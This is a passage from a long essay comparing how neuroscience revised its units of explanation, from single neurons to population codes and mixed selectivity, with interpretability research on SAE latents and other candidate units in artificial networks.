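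With all 224 cells, the population vector missed the true direction of movement by an average of 15.8 degrees across the eight targets. With 12 cells picked at random, the average error was 29.7 degrees, and with 12 cells from a second monkey it was 30.4. Accuracy therefore came from the number of cells rather than from a small set of specialized cells. In related experiments on two-dimensional reaches, the vector pointed towards the target before the arm moved, and it kept pointing there while a monkey waited for a signal to start.

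The finding weakens Barlow's proposal that a neuron's firing rate reflects the certainty that a particular pattern is present. But it breaks only partly with the single-neuron doctrine, because each cell still has its own preferred direction and the population code adds these directions together. MacLean and Hatsopoulos place such sums of individually tuned neurons at one end of a spectrum of population codes.

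The result also doesn't show that the brain computes such a sum. Adding a second 90° cell to the four in the table shifts the arrow for the same 30° movement to about 41°. The method works well only if preferred directions are spread evenly or the decoder corrects for their unevenness. Sharpee adds in *Reading out responses of large neural population with minimal information loss* that the population vector discards much of the information in the cells' responses, and so is unlikely to be how parts of the nervous system communicate.

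### Rotations in motor cortex

The next step was to give up the search for each motor neuron's variable. In 2012 Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, contrasted two kinds of explanation. On the traditional one, each neuron's rate is a function of movement parameters such as hand velocity. On the other, the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the present activity of the whole population largely determines what the population does next:

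dr/dt = f(r) + u

The list r contains the firing rates of all the neurons, dr/dt is how fast they change, f is a fixed rule, and u is input from elsewhere. A pendulum works this way, since its position and velocity now determine both a moment later. If the rule f generates movement, a neuron's tuning to hand velocity may be incidental.

The simplest rule of this kind is a rotation. Suppose that two patterns of activity, x and y, underlie all the neurons' rates and push each other round in a circle:

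dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx

The number ω sets the speed of rotation. Preparation for a leftward reach puts the system at (1, 0), and preparation for a rightward reach puts it at (−1, 0). Suppose a neuron's firing rate rises and falls with x. At the start, it fires more for the leftward reach. After a quarter turn, x is zero in both cases and the neuron fires equally for both. After a half turn, it fires more for the rightward reach. A plot of this neuron's tuning alone would show the tuning vanish and then reverse, although the rule never changes.

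Real neurons in motor cortex do something similar. Churchland and colleagues found that a cell's tuning while the monkey prepared a reach was, on average, almost uncorrelated with its tuning during the reach. They analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from four monkeys and 364 more from electrode arrays implanted in two of them. The recordings formed nine data sets, each covering 27 to 108 types of reach. They first reduced each data set to the six patterns of activity that accounted for most of its variation, then searched those six dimensions for the plane in which the activity rotated most consistently.

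In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the population state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The plane of rotation accounted for 28 per cent of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations at different speeds together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent. Shuffled data did not produce these consistent rotations. More importantly, neither did simulated populations of neurons tuned to velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, even when the simulations matched the real recordings in firing rates and noise. The activity of the recorded muscles did not rotate consistently either, but adding a fast and a slow rotation in a model reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity almost perfectly. Rotating activity could therefore produce a reach that is not rhythmic.

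The paper became one of the most influential in the field, with about 1,500 citations according to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*. Researchers have since argued over what the rotations mean. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) reports that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak rates in a consistent order across conditions. If so, describing the population as a rotating state may only be another way of saying that individual cells peak in sequence. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes such rotations to waves of activity that spread across the cortex.

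Other experiments tested how general the rotations are and whether the motor cortex generates them. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) did not find the same dynamics when monkeys grasped objects. According to *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), rotations also occur in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, when a monkey corrects its posture after a push on the arm. This result fits a system that reacts to feedback at least as well as one that runs on its own. The rotations are a real pattern in the data that the velocity-tuned models did not predict, but it is less certain that they are the mechanism that generates reaches.

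Interventions give better evidence that joint activity matters in its own right. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with activity in their motor cortex, then changed the rule that translated this activity into cursor movement. Some new rules required only combinations of firing rates that the neurons already tended to produce, while others required combinations that broke the neurons' usual correlations. The monkeys learned the first kind much more readily within a session. This limit was on which firing rates could occur together, so a list of each neuron's tuning would not reveal it.

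### Mixed selectivity and the exclusive-or

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for flexible behaviour, were the hardest to interpret one at a time. Many of them respond to combinations of what an animal sees, what it remembers and which task it is doing. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this mixing is useful, even though it would be a nuisance to an experimenter looking for one meaning per cell. The exclusive-or task shows why it is useful.

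Suppose that an animal must respond if a light is on or a tone is playing, but not both. Let A be 1 when the light is on and B be 1 when the tone is playing, with 0 otherwise. Two purely selective neurons report A and B. A simple readout neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. The task sets four conditions:

- neither stimulus: 0 must not exceed t
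- light alone: w₁ must exceed t
- tone alone: w₂ must exceed t
- both: w₁ + w₂ must not exceed t

The middle two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t cannot be negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which violates the last condition, so no choice of weights works. The task becomes solvable with an added mixed neuron that fires only when the light and the tone occur together, so that its rate is A × B. The readout A + B − 2AB then equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct answer in each.

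The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron whose response is A + B would add nothing, because the readout can already compute that sum from the pure neurons. The two pure neurons place the four situations at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding a neuron whose response is A × B lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the two pairs. There are 16 ways to divide four situations into "respond" and "do not respond". A simple readout can learn 14 of them from the pure neurons alone, and all 16 with the extra neuron.

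Rigotti and colleagues applied the same kind of counting to recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, from a set of four. It then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. The researchers estimated how many ways of splitting these conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn from the neurons' activity. They used the logarithm of that number to estimate the activity's dimensionality, meaning the number of independent ways it varied.

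Dimensionality was higher when the analysis included nonlinear mixing. It was also lower when the monkey made a mistake than on correct trials, and this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear mixing. The mixing was therefore related to performance and was more than noise in the recordings, though the relationship is only a correlation. Ebitz and Hayden point out that a classifier may also fail because the responses are noisier, and that at least some mistakes happen when an animal is exploring, which makes activity noisier. In other studies, dimensionality rose during exploration.

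Vaccari and colleagues list further advantages of mixed coding, such as fewer decoding errors when there is noise. Mixed coding needs more neurons than a purely selective code but no more spikes. They also report that in the parietal cortex of rats judging the frequency of flashes and clicks, neurons rarely responded only to the choice or only to the kind of stimulus, yet a linear classifier could easily decode both from the population. Mixing was less complete in the parietal cortex of a paralysed person who imagined or attempted movements. Separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, and each group mixed information about the side of the body and about whether the movement was imagined or attempted.

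Mixing plays a different role in these results than in the superposition hypothesis, where overlap is a drawback of storing more features than the network has dimensions. In the exclusive-or task, two neurons are already enough to store the two features, and the mixed neuron is useful because it makes a new computation easy.

### What the population doctrine claims

By the late 2010s these strands had a common name, the neural population doctrine. In *Towards the neural population doctrine*, Saxena and Cunningham (2019) drew together work on decoding, dynamics, artificial networks and how neurons' activity varies together, and saw a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden acknowledge that the doctrine is an old idea, but say its concepts and methods have changed. Large recordings helped, but they are not sufficient for studying populations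 this way, nor are they necessary, since Georgopoulos recorded neurons one at a time.

The concepts of the population approach closely resemble those of interpretability. The firing rates of all recorded neurons at one moment form a neural state, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, much like an activation vector. The states that occur fill only part of this space, and Ebitz and Hayden call that part the neural manifold. A coding dimension is a direction along which the state changes with some variable, and several such directions span a subspace. Dynamics are the forces that move the state from one point to another.

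Population-level descriptions can capture things that labels for single neurons miss. In one area of the visual cortex, the direction of the neural state indicates which object an animal is looking at. Andrew Jaegle and colleagues found that the state's distance from zero predicts how well the animal will later remember the object. To find this, they had to count the activity of all the cells, including those that prefer other objects. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a researcher studying one neuron at a time would have done so.

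Neurons that are not tuned to a variable can also help to encode it. Suppose neuron P averages 20 spikes per second for one stimulus and 24 for another, but a shared fluctuation of up to 10 spikes per second obscures the difference. Neuron Q averages 20 for both stimuli and has the same fluctuation. Subtracting Q's rate from P's leaves exactly 0 for the first stimulus and 4 for the second. Q carries no information about the stimulus on its own, so a catalogue of selective cells would omit it, even though this readout depends on it.

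It is unclear whether this is a new kind of explanation. PhilEvents' *A Population Doctrine in Neuroscience Workshop* announces a meeting of neuroscientists, philosophers and historians on whether population methods offer unique insights or are "more of the same". Anyone who knew the rates of P and Q together could work out the result above without a new doctrine. Ebitz and Hayden accept that some population findings may follow entirely from the properties of single neurons, but they argue that a description can still be valuable if it suggests a new prediction. This argument supports using the population as a methodological unit, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the population is the fundamental unit of computation.

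In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer defended the stronger claim for cognition. They contrasted two views, one named after Sherrington and the other after John Hopfield, a physicist who in 1982 described a network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. The Sherringtonian view explains thinking as Sherrington explained reflexes, by tracing how specific neurons transform signals and pass them to specific others. The Hopfieldian view explains thinking by movements within a space of possible population states, or by transformations from one such space to another.

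The moving-dots experiment illustrates the difference. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons tuned to leftward and rightward motion send signals to other neurons, which add up the difference between those signals until the total crosses a threshold. On the Hopfieldian account, the evidence is a position in a space, and the decision is a path through it. The shape of the path depends little on which cells the experimenter sampled.

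In Barack and Krakauer's account, a Sherringtonian can accept population codes. A population code is Sherringtonian if every neuron has a definite role because of its own properties and connections, as in the population vector. The dispute is over which explains thought directly, single neurons or the population's activity. In the Hopfieldian view, the population's activity explains the thought, and single neurons help to explain that activity, just as a fast ball explains why a window broke and someone's throw explains why the ball was fast.

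### Selective cells, cell types and astrocytes

Some single neurons are hard to treat as secondary to populations. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells in the neighbouring cortex fire when it is at any of several regularly spaced spots. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described human neurons that responded to very different pictures of the same person, including one that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Barack and Krakauer reply that a correlation between one cell and a variable does not show that the cell computes with it, and that grid cells may result from how a population learns to keep track of position. The first reply is sound, but it applies equally to populations. Ebitz and Hayden themselves say that when researchers can decode an option's value from a brain region, the value signal may be a by-product of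 making the choice that no other region uses.

There is also causal evidence that a single neuron can sometimes influence behaviour. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to report electrical stimulation of the cortex, then stimulated one neuron at a time. The rats responded slightly more often than they did without stimulation. We would also expect a small effect if behaviour depends mostly on many neurons.

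Vaccari and colleagues suspect that some apparently selective neurons are mixed neurons that nobody has tested thoroughly. A neuron may respond to one variable in a simple task and to others in a richer one. It is therefore hard to establish that a neuron is purely selective, since testing any new variable might show that it is mixed. Vaccari and colleagues also admit that the distinction depends partly on how researchers divide the world into variables. Researchers call a neuron selective if it responds to location, even though location combines a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, but mixed if it responds to a combination of location and context.

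Another defence of the single neuron is that treating neurons only as axes of a space leaves out the computation inside each one. Fitch (2023) argues in *Cellular computation and cognition* that a biological neuron is itself a computer, with roughly the processing power of an entire artificial network from the 1990s. Its dendrites can combine nearby inputs in nonlinear ways before the cell body receives them. Researchers have recorded exclusive-or responses in the dendrites of human cortical neurons kept alive in a dish. The population in the exclusive-or example also depended on the mixed neuron multiplying its inputs.

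It also leaves out what kind of cell each neuron is. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the outline of a workshop in which Barack and Krakauer took part, lists several things the Hopfieldian view has yet to incorporate, including cell types, the benefits of tuned neurons and the circuits that produce representational spaces. The outline leaves open whether the two views will merge, one will absorb the other or both will remain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, combining its wiring with recordings from about 75,000 neurons. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other. A cell's tuning therefore helps predict its connections, which makes the tuning hard to dismiss as incidental.

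However, cell types do not restore the old doctrine. *From genes to dynamics*, a recent essay in The Transmitter, notes that genetically defined types seldom have fixed or isolated functions, and that their contribution depends on what the rest of the circuit is doing. It also warns that averaging over a population can hide the diversity that drives the population's changes.

Neural populations, unlike single neurons, have no clear boundaries. Mark Humphries argues in The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population* that researchers usually apply the word to whatever cells they happened to record together. Electrodes yield populations of a few hundred neurons, and calcium imaging, which detects activity by fluorescence, yields up to a million. Anatomical borders are little better, because neurons connect across them. Humphries would prefer to count two groups as separate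 populations if the activity of each has only a weak effect on the other. But such boundaries shift with the state of the brain. During deep sleep, neurons across many millimetres of cortex oscillate together, and groups that were independent during waking no longer are. He concludes that the neural population is a "convenient fiction" and probably does not exist.

That conclusion is too strong if it means that joint activity explains nothing, because Sadtler's monkeys found some combinations of firing rates harder to produce than others, whatever we call the group of cells. The conclusion does count against treating a population as a unit in the way a cell is, with a boundary that different methods would locate in the same place. *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* (2024) shows how broad the usage has become, applying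 the population doctrine to patterns across recording sites in the human brain while still describing the doctrine as "emerging".

Both doctrines may also be too narrow because they count only neurons. Astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that McGuire mentions as a challenge to neuron-centred accounts, respond to the chemicals that neurons release and can alter neurons' activity. Yu Mu and colleagues (2019) studied a related type, the radial astrocyte, in young zebrafish in a virtual environment. When the experimenters made swimming useless by freezing the scenery, the fish struggled for a while and then gave up. The astrocytes tracked the failures, with their calcium rising after each failed attempt, and artificially activating them suppressed swimming. In 2025 Lefton and colleagues reported that noradrenaline, a chemical associated with alertness, weakens certain synapses in the mouse hippocampus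 by acting on astrocytes, and that the effect survived when they removed the relevant receptor from the neurons. These findings concern particular circuits and slow changes of state, so they don't make the astrocyte a general replacement for the neuron, but they do mean that a recording of every neuron could still omit part of a computation.

Of the four outcomes distinguished earlier, demotion comes closest to describing what happened to the single neuron. For much of motor and association cortex, researchers now treat it as a real part of a larger pattern that explains more. The demotion is incomplete, since Ebitz and Hayden say only that the population doctrine is "drawing level" with its rival and that a new level of analysis need not displace the old one. Neuroscientists still use the neuron as their unit where cells are strongly selective, or when they are asking how a circuit produces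 its activity. The old measurements also kept much of their value. Georgopoulos needed each cell's preferred direction to compute his vector, and Rigotti's team worked with recordings that two of its members had made for an earlier study. But the inference from "this cell responds to X" to "this cell is how the brain represents X" became less accepted.

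## How far the history of neuroscience predicts the future of interpretability

The changes of unit in neuroscience suggest a simple argument about interpretability:

1. Neuroscientists have revised their unit of explanation more than once.
2. Interpretability researchers study a similar kind of system with similar methods.
3. They have already repeated neuroscience's early steps, starting with single neurons and then turning to patterns across many neurons.
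4. They will therefore probably have to revise their current units too.

The argument from neuroscience's history is an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two fields are and how similar the things they study are. It also leaves open what kind of revision to expect, and researchers would lose much less by giving the SAE latent a lesser role than by abandoning it.

### Few of the changes were revolutions

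Predictions of this kind often borrow from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn called the concepts and practices that a field takes for granted its paradigm. Researchers working within a paradigm solve puzzles and expect anomalies, or results that don't fit, to make sense eventually. If serious anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis, which ends when researchers adopt a new paradigm incompatible with the old one. A young field may be pre-paradigmatic, meaning that no single set of ideas dominates it yet.

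Parker compared five changes in neuroscience with this pattern and found two clear revolutions. In one, physiologists gave up the idea that "animal spirits" flow from cavities in the brain through hollow nerves and inflate the muscles. Seventeenth-century experimenters had found that muscles do not gain volume when they contract, but defenders of the spirits explained such results away until Luigi Galvani, through his work on frogs, offered electricity as an alternative. In the other, researchers accepted that different parts of the cortex have different functions. Parker thinks the discovery that adult brains grow new neurons was a revolution only for some researchers. He does not count the neuron doctrine or chemical transmission between neurons as revolutions, because each emerged from a contest between two ideas when neither was yet the paradigm.

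As Parker reads the history, the nerve net was a candidate for neuroscience's unit but was never established as one. That leaves the single neuron, as the carrier of meaning, as the main example of an established unit that neuroscientists revised, and they reduced its role without abandoning it. The history therefore supports a forecast of wholesale replacement less than a list of past units would suggest.

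The history of neuroscience may even suggest that interpretability's current units will last. In *Zoom In*, an essay that helped make features and circuits the units of interpretability, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that Kuhn's account of pre-paradigmatic fields felt "eerily reminiscent" of their own. If they were right, the closest parallel is the dispute between Golgi and Cajal. Cajal's unit, the neuron, won that dispute and has lasted for more than 130 years.

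### New tools and old anomalies

When to expect a change of unit depends on what causes one. Bickle (2016), in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, argues that revolutions in the field since the 1950s have come from new tools rather than anomalies. One of his examples is the fine-tipped microelectrode, which let researchers assign response properties to individual neurons. He says a revolutionary tool solves a "motivating problem" that everyone in the field already understands. In the 1980s, for example, Morris gave rats a drug that blocked the strengthening of synapses, and they became worse at remembering where a platform was hidden under water. The drug might also have disturbed the hippocampus in other ways. This possibility didn't puzzle researchers, but they couldn't rule it out until Alcino Silva and colleagues disabled a single gene in mice instead.

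Parker replies that a tool can transform experiments without changing any concepts. Bickle counts optogenetics, the control of chosen neurons with light, as a revolution, but Edward Boyden, who helped develop it, wrote that it had led to no major paradigm shift. Conversely, researchers can have the evidence for a new idea long before they accept it. Joseph Altman reported new neurons in adult rats and cats in the 1960s, using a radioactive label. The field accepted the finding only after the 1990s, when several groups obtained similar results with a newer label. Parker attributes the delay mainly to commitment to the old view.

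Bickle and Parker disagree partly about what counts as a revolution. Bickle means a development that opens up a lot of new work, whereas Parker requires a change of concepts. Parker's standard is more relevant here because a unit of explanation is a concept, although the microelectrode shows how a tool can favour one concept over another.

The arrival of SAEs fits Parker's account better. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the underlying method, sparse coding, in the 1990s as a model of the visual cortex, but interpretability researchers took it up in earnest only after the superposition hypothesis gave them a reason to look for directions. If Bickle is right about what comes next, researchers will keep using the latent until somebody builds a better instrument. But evidence against it may already be published if Parker is right, and researchers may be explaining it away as neuroscientists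 once explained away Altman's neurons.

### A shared history, partly copied

The two fields are most alike in their methods. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in cats, and they ablate parts of a network as neuroscientists lesion parts of a brain. Even the standards for a publishable result are similar. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

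Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", or small paradigms. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and centred on neurons. Its main anomaly was the polysemantic neuron. The second wave centred on sparse dictionaries. He thinks it entered its own crisis in 2025 because researchers still lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature and had mixed results when putting latents to practical use.

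Hu and colleagues find a similar sequence in work on vision networks. Researchers first identified individual neurons that responded to recognisable objects. They then found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task, although intervening on some selective neurons did change the output. Neuroscientists had gone through much the same stages with face cells. They found the cells, showed that stimulating or silencing face-selective regions changes perception, and still had to work out what computation the cells perform.

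The parallel between neuroscience and interpretability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two histories are not independent. If interpretability researchers borrowed their methods from neuroscience, they could have repeated its steps by imitating it, whatever the networks were like. The shared methods could also mislead both fields in the same way. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscience's standard tools quickly find what researchers are looking for.

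Interpretability researchers seem to have moved away from single neurons without imitating neuroscientists. Neuroscientists had long known about mixed selectivity, but according to Sharkey, interpretability researchers failed to import the idea and discovered polysemantic neurons for themselves. Limited recording equipment can't explain their early focus on single neurons, because they could read whole layers from the start. They gave up the neuron as their main unit because the networks were hard to describe in terms of single neurons. This is the best evidence that the parallel with neuroscience reflects something about neural networks as well as the habits of the people studying them.

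Even so, it is hard to say which stage of neuroscience's history interpretability has reached. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the adoption of SAEs to neuroscience's move from single neurons to populations. A latent's direction usually involves many neurons, but researchers label latents one at a time, look for the inputs that excite each one most, and expect only a few to be active at once. In these respects a latent is more like one of Barlow's cardinal cells than a neural population. If the paper's comparison is right, interpretability has already made its equivalent of the move to populations, but if the latent is closer to a cardinal cell, that move is still to come and the latent will lose its place as the main unit.

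Hu and colleagues use the parallel to support their proposal that a unit is a hypothesis, which researchers should test against its neighbours, and do not try to predict the next unit. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population, and someone who finds a population pattern should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. Rigotti's team showed why this matters when they could still decode the task variables from a recorded prefrontal population after leaving out the individually selective neurons.

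Hu and colleagues also describe neuroscience as progressing by splitting a broad question into narrower ones. "How does the brain recognise objects?" became questions about which factors the brain represents, how it organises and transforms them, and how later areas read them out. If each question calls for a different unit, interpretability researchers could add units and keep the latent.

### What survives when a theory fails

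A more general argument from past failure doesn't depend on brains and artificial networks being especially alike. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but whose central entities, we now believe, do not exist. His examples included phlogiston, the ether that supposedly carried light, and caloric, a fluid once thought to be heat. He guessed that such theories outnumber the successful past theories whose entities we still accept by about six to one. The argument, which philosophers call the pessimistic induction, is that if successful theories have usually been wrong about what exists, ours probably are too.

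The main reply is that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive. Stathis Psillos defended this view with the example of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric and used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. According to Psillos, the correction needed only the assumption that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, which physicists still accept. Parker treats the same episode as a warning, because Laplace combined a wrong theory of heat with wrong measurements, and the two errors cancelled out to give a close match. Some of his success was therefore luck, so a correct prediction doesn't always show that any particular part of a theory is right.

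The part of a theory that survives can also be rather small. Parker quotes the physiologist Michael Foster, who thought that Descartes's account of the nervous system would look fairly modern if one replaced the animal spirits with nerve impulses and the tubes with neurons. Foster was right, but those substitutions leave little except the idea that something travels along nerves and produces movement. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argued that the surviving parts are easy to identify once we have the later theory, but that scientists at the time often considered the parts that were later discarded indispensable.

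If researchers stopped using SAE latents, a finding such as "this layer carries information about Korean text, and changing that information changes the output" could still hold, because it does not depend on how they divide up the layer. The claim that "this layer contains 4,096 meaningful parts" does depend on that division, so researchers would have to give it up. The reply to Laudan also applies only to theories that have had substantial success. If latents add little to what researchers can predict without them, there is less reason to expect even part of the theory behind them to last.

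### How artificial networks differ from brains

Some differences between brains and AI models make it more likely that interpretability will find a unit that lasts, while others mainly help researchers discover sooner that a unit is wrong.

**Every weight in an artificial network is readable.** Neuroscientists have worked hard to build connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons. But as *Visualizing Weights* explains, a connectome shows only which weights are not zero, not how strong they are or whether each connection excites or inhibits. Because Olah and colleagues had all of an artificial network's weights, they could read off how certain neurons detect curves, set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and obtain similar behaviour. A unit that passes a test like this has a better chance of lasting than one known only from its responses.

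Because a network's weights are readable, researchers can also propose units that neuroscientists could hardly have tried. Sharkey's candidate for the next unit is the "mechanism", a part of the network's weights that does one job. His approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights. It aims to use as few components as possible for each input and to keep each one simple. Suppose a layer doubles its first input number and triples its second. Its weights are the sum of a doubling part and a tripling part, and for the input (1, 0) one can delete the tripling part without changing the output. The requirement that the components sum to the original weights limits how finely one can split them, whereas an SAE's designer can keep adding latents.

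Sharkey says the methods are not yet robust or scalable enough to establish a third wave. In a reply to him, Adam Shai rewrote part of the argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and asked why the parameter version was so different. One real difference is that the components must sum to the network's weights, but this doesn't guarantee that they correspond to separate jobs. Being able to read the weights makes it easier to confirm a good unit and to find an alternative to a bad one.

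Interpretability researchers can replay inputs exactly, record every neuron's response to millions of them without noise, and return to the same neurons later. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that different groups can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in another researcher's animal cannot examine it. There can also be far fewer neurons to study. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the vision network InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because many of its neurons are copies that share the same weights. These advantages should shorten disputes about what a unit does, but they don't make it more likely that researchers have chosen the right unit. With an electron microscope, Golgi and Cajal would have settled their argument sooner, and neuroscientists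 would have abandoned the nerve net earlier.

Researchers can retrain copies of a model and discard units that are accidents of one training run before building a theory on them. This makes the units they keep more likely to last. But a unit could recur more because of the copies' shared design or training data than because of anything common to neural networks in general.

Neuroscientists have to accept the brain as they find it, whereas engineers can train a network so that its parts are easier to describe, for example by making most of its connections zero. This is the clearest route to a lasting unit, because engineers can make the network fit the unit. But the unit would apply only to networks built this way, and would last only if developers kept building them.

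The same freedom can also make a unit obsolete sooner. AI developers replace their models every few months and sometimes change the architecture, so a unit that suited the old models may not suit the new ones. Neuroscience has no precedent for this, because the human brain has not changed noticeably since Golgi stained it. Olah and colleagues suspected that similar features form in different networks, and had seen curve detectors in several vision models. If their suspicion turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these "stop changing every year".

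**All the components of an artificial network are known.** He and colleagues contrast the simple arithmetic of an artificial neuron with a biological neuron, which exchanges chemicals with its surroundings and works alongside many other types of cell. Interpretability researchers will not find that they have overlooked a type of component, as neuroscientists overlooked astrocytes, so one source of revision in neuroscience is absent. However, He and colleagues also suggest that learning may depend more on local signals in the brain than in artificial networks, which could make the brain's functions more modular and therefore easier to assign to particular parts.

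Even with full access to a network, researchers cannot test everything. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, fully understanding a circuit can require a number of ablations that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of just 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets, far too many to test. Shai goes further and takes the field's limited progress, after several years of easy experiments on an intelligent system, as weak evidence that the framework from neuroscience is itself wrong. If he is right, easier experiments will not make the current units work, though they should help show that the units are wrong.

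### A handful of cases, chosen afterwards

The historical record is also very small. Laplace, the same mathematician, proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again: if it happened in k of n past cases, the chance for the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to neuroscience's units, the rule gives very different answers depending on how one counts:

| How one counts the past units | Replaced | Chance that the next one is replaced |
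|---|---|---|
| The nerve net and the single neuron as carrier of meaning both count as replaced | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The nerve cell is added as a unit that survived | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| The single neuron counts as demoted, not replaced | 1 of 3 | 40% |

These percentages show how much the prediction depends on a few decisions about classification, but they are not serious forecasts. The rule treats the cases as comparable and independent, even though the single-neuron doctrine presupposes the neuron doctrine and interpretability differs from neuroscience in the ways just described.

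Hindsight makes those decisions harder. Kuhn thought that textbooks rewrite a science's past to look like steady progress, and scientists do the same to their own work. Otto Loewi said that his experiment on chemical transmission came to him in a dream and that he had his proof by five in the morning, but Parker notes that the experiments took weeks. The sequence from nerve net to cell to single neuron to population also simplifies what happened. Hebb proposed the cell assembly in 1949, more than twenty years before Barlow published his dogmas, and the cortical column does not fit the sequence.

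The choice of neuroscience as the precedent is open to the same objection. Olah and colleagues instead modelled their three claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was badly wrong about how cells form, which he compared to the growth of crystals, but biologists still accept the cell as the basic unit of living things. Laudan collected failures, whereas Olah and colleagues named cells, DNA and atoms as examples of what science gains by "zooming in". Neither list is a random sample of scientific units, and the forecast depends so much on which cases are chosen that it should carry less weight than direct tests on the networks.

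## Signs of a wrong unit, and a test on a chip whose parts are known

Testing a unit directly requires some idea of what failure would look like. The historical cases from neuroscience and current papers on interpretability together suggest eight signs that a field is using the wrong unit. They are a compilation, not an established checklist:

1. The unit does not recur when researchers repeat the measurement.
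2. It keeps splitting under finer tools.
3. It leaves a large remainder unexplained.
4. Its meaning shifts with context.
5. It also turns up where there is nothing to find.
6. The regularity sits at another level.
7. Removing the unit does not have the predicted effect.
8. A rival unit explains as much for less.

None of them is conclusive, because a good unit can sometimes show the same sign.

### Repetition, splitting and remainders

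*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a brain-imaging study in which different research groups analysed the same data for the same question and got different results. A region that counts as active only under one team's analysis choices is a doubtful unit. A similar test for a network would be to retrain the model or the SAE from another seed and count how many of the parts reappear. But real parts can fail to reappear if the tool finds only a sample of them. Golgi's stain blackens only a few cells, so staining similar tissue twice would pick out different cells, all of them real. An SAE with too few latents for the network's features might likewise find a different selection each time.

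The cortical column kept splitting into narrower columns as researchers tolerated less variation in preferred angle. A similar test for an SAE would be to enlarge the dictionary and check whether the latents keep splitting and whether the pieces affect the output differently. The second check matters because good units also have parts. A register, the small store where a processor holds a number, consists of many transistors, but engineers still explain processors in terms of registers because those transistors do one job together.

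A remainder is whatever the description leaves out. In 2006 Elad Schneidman and colleagues found that a model treating neurons in the retina as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them fired together, even though pairs of neurons were only weakly correlated. In a language model, researchers can replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This measure is a better guide than the size of the reconstruction error, which doesn't indicate whether later layers use the missing information.

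### Shifting meanings and false alarms

Many neurons in motor cortex changed their preferred direction between preparing a reach and making it, which was a reason to doubt that they represented direction. Researchers could look for the same problem in a network by testing a part on many kinds of text, not only on the examples that suggested its label.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) discusses a case from the indirect-object circuit. If a sentence begins "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had found "name mover" heads that copy the name into the answer, and "backup" heads that seemed to do so only after the experimenters removed the name movers. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when the model is intact, so the label "backup" depended on a narrow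 set of sentences. A unit that changes with context is not necessarily the wrong unit, though. A register on a chip holds different numbers from one moment to the next, but its job stays the same.

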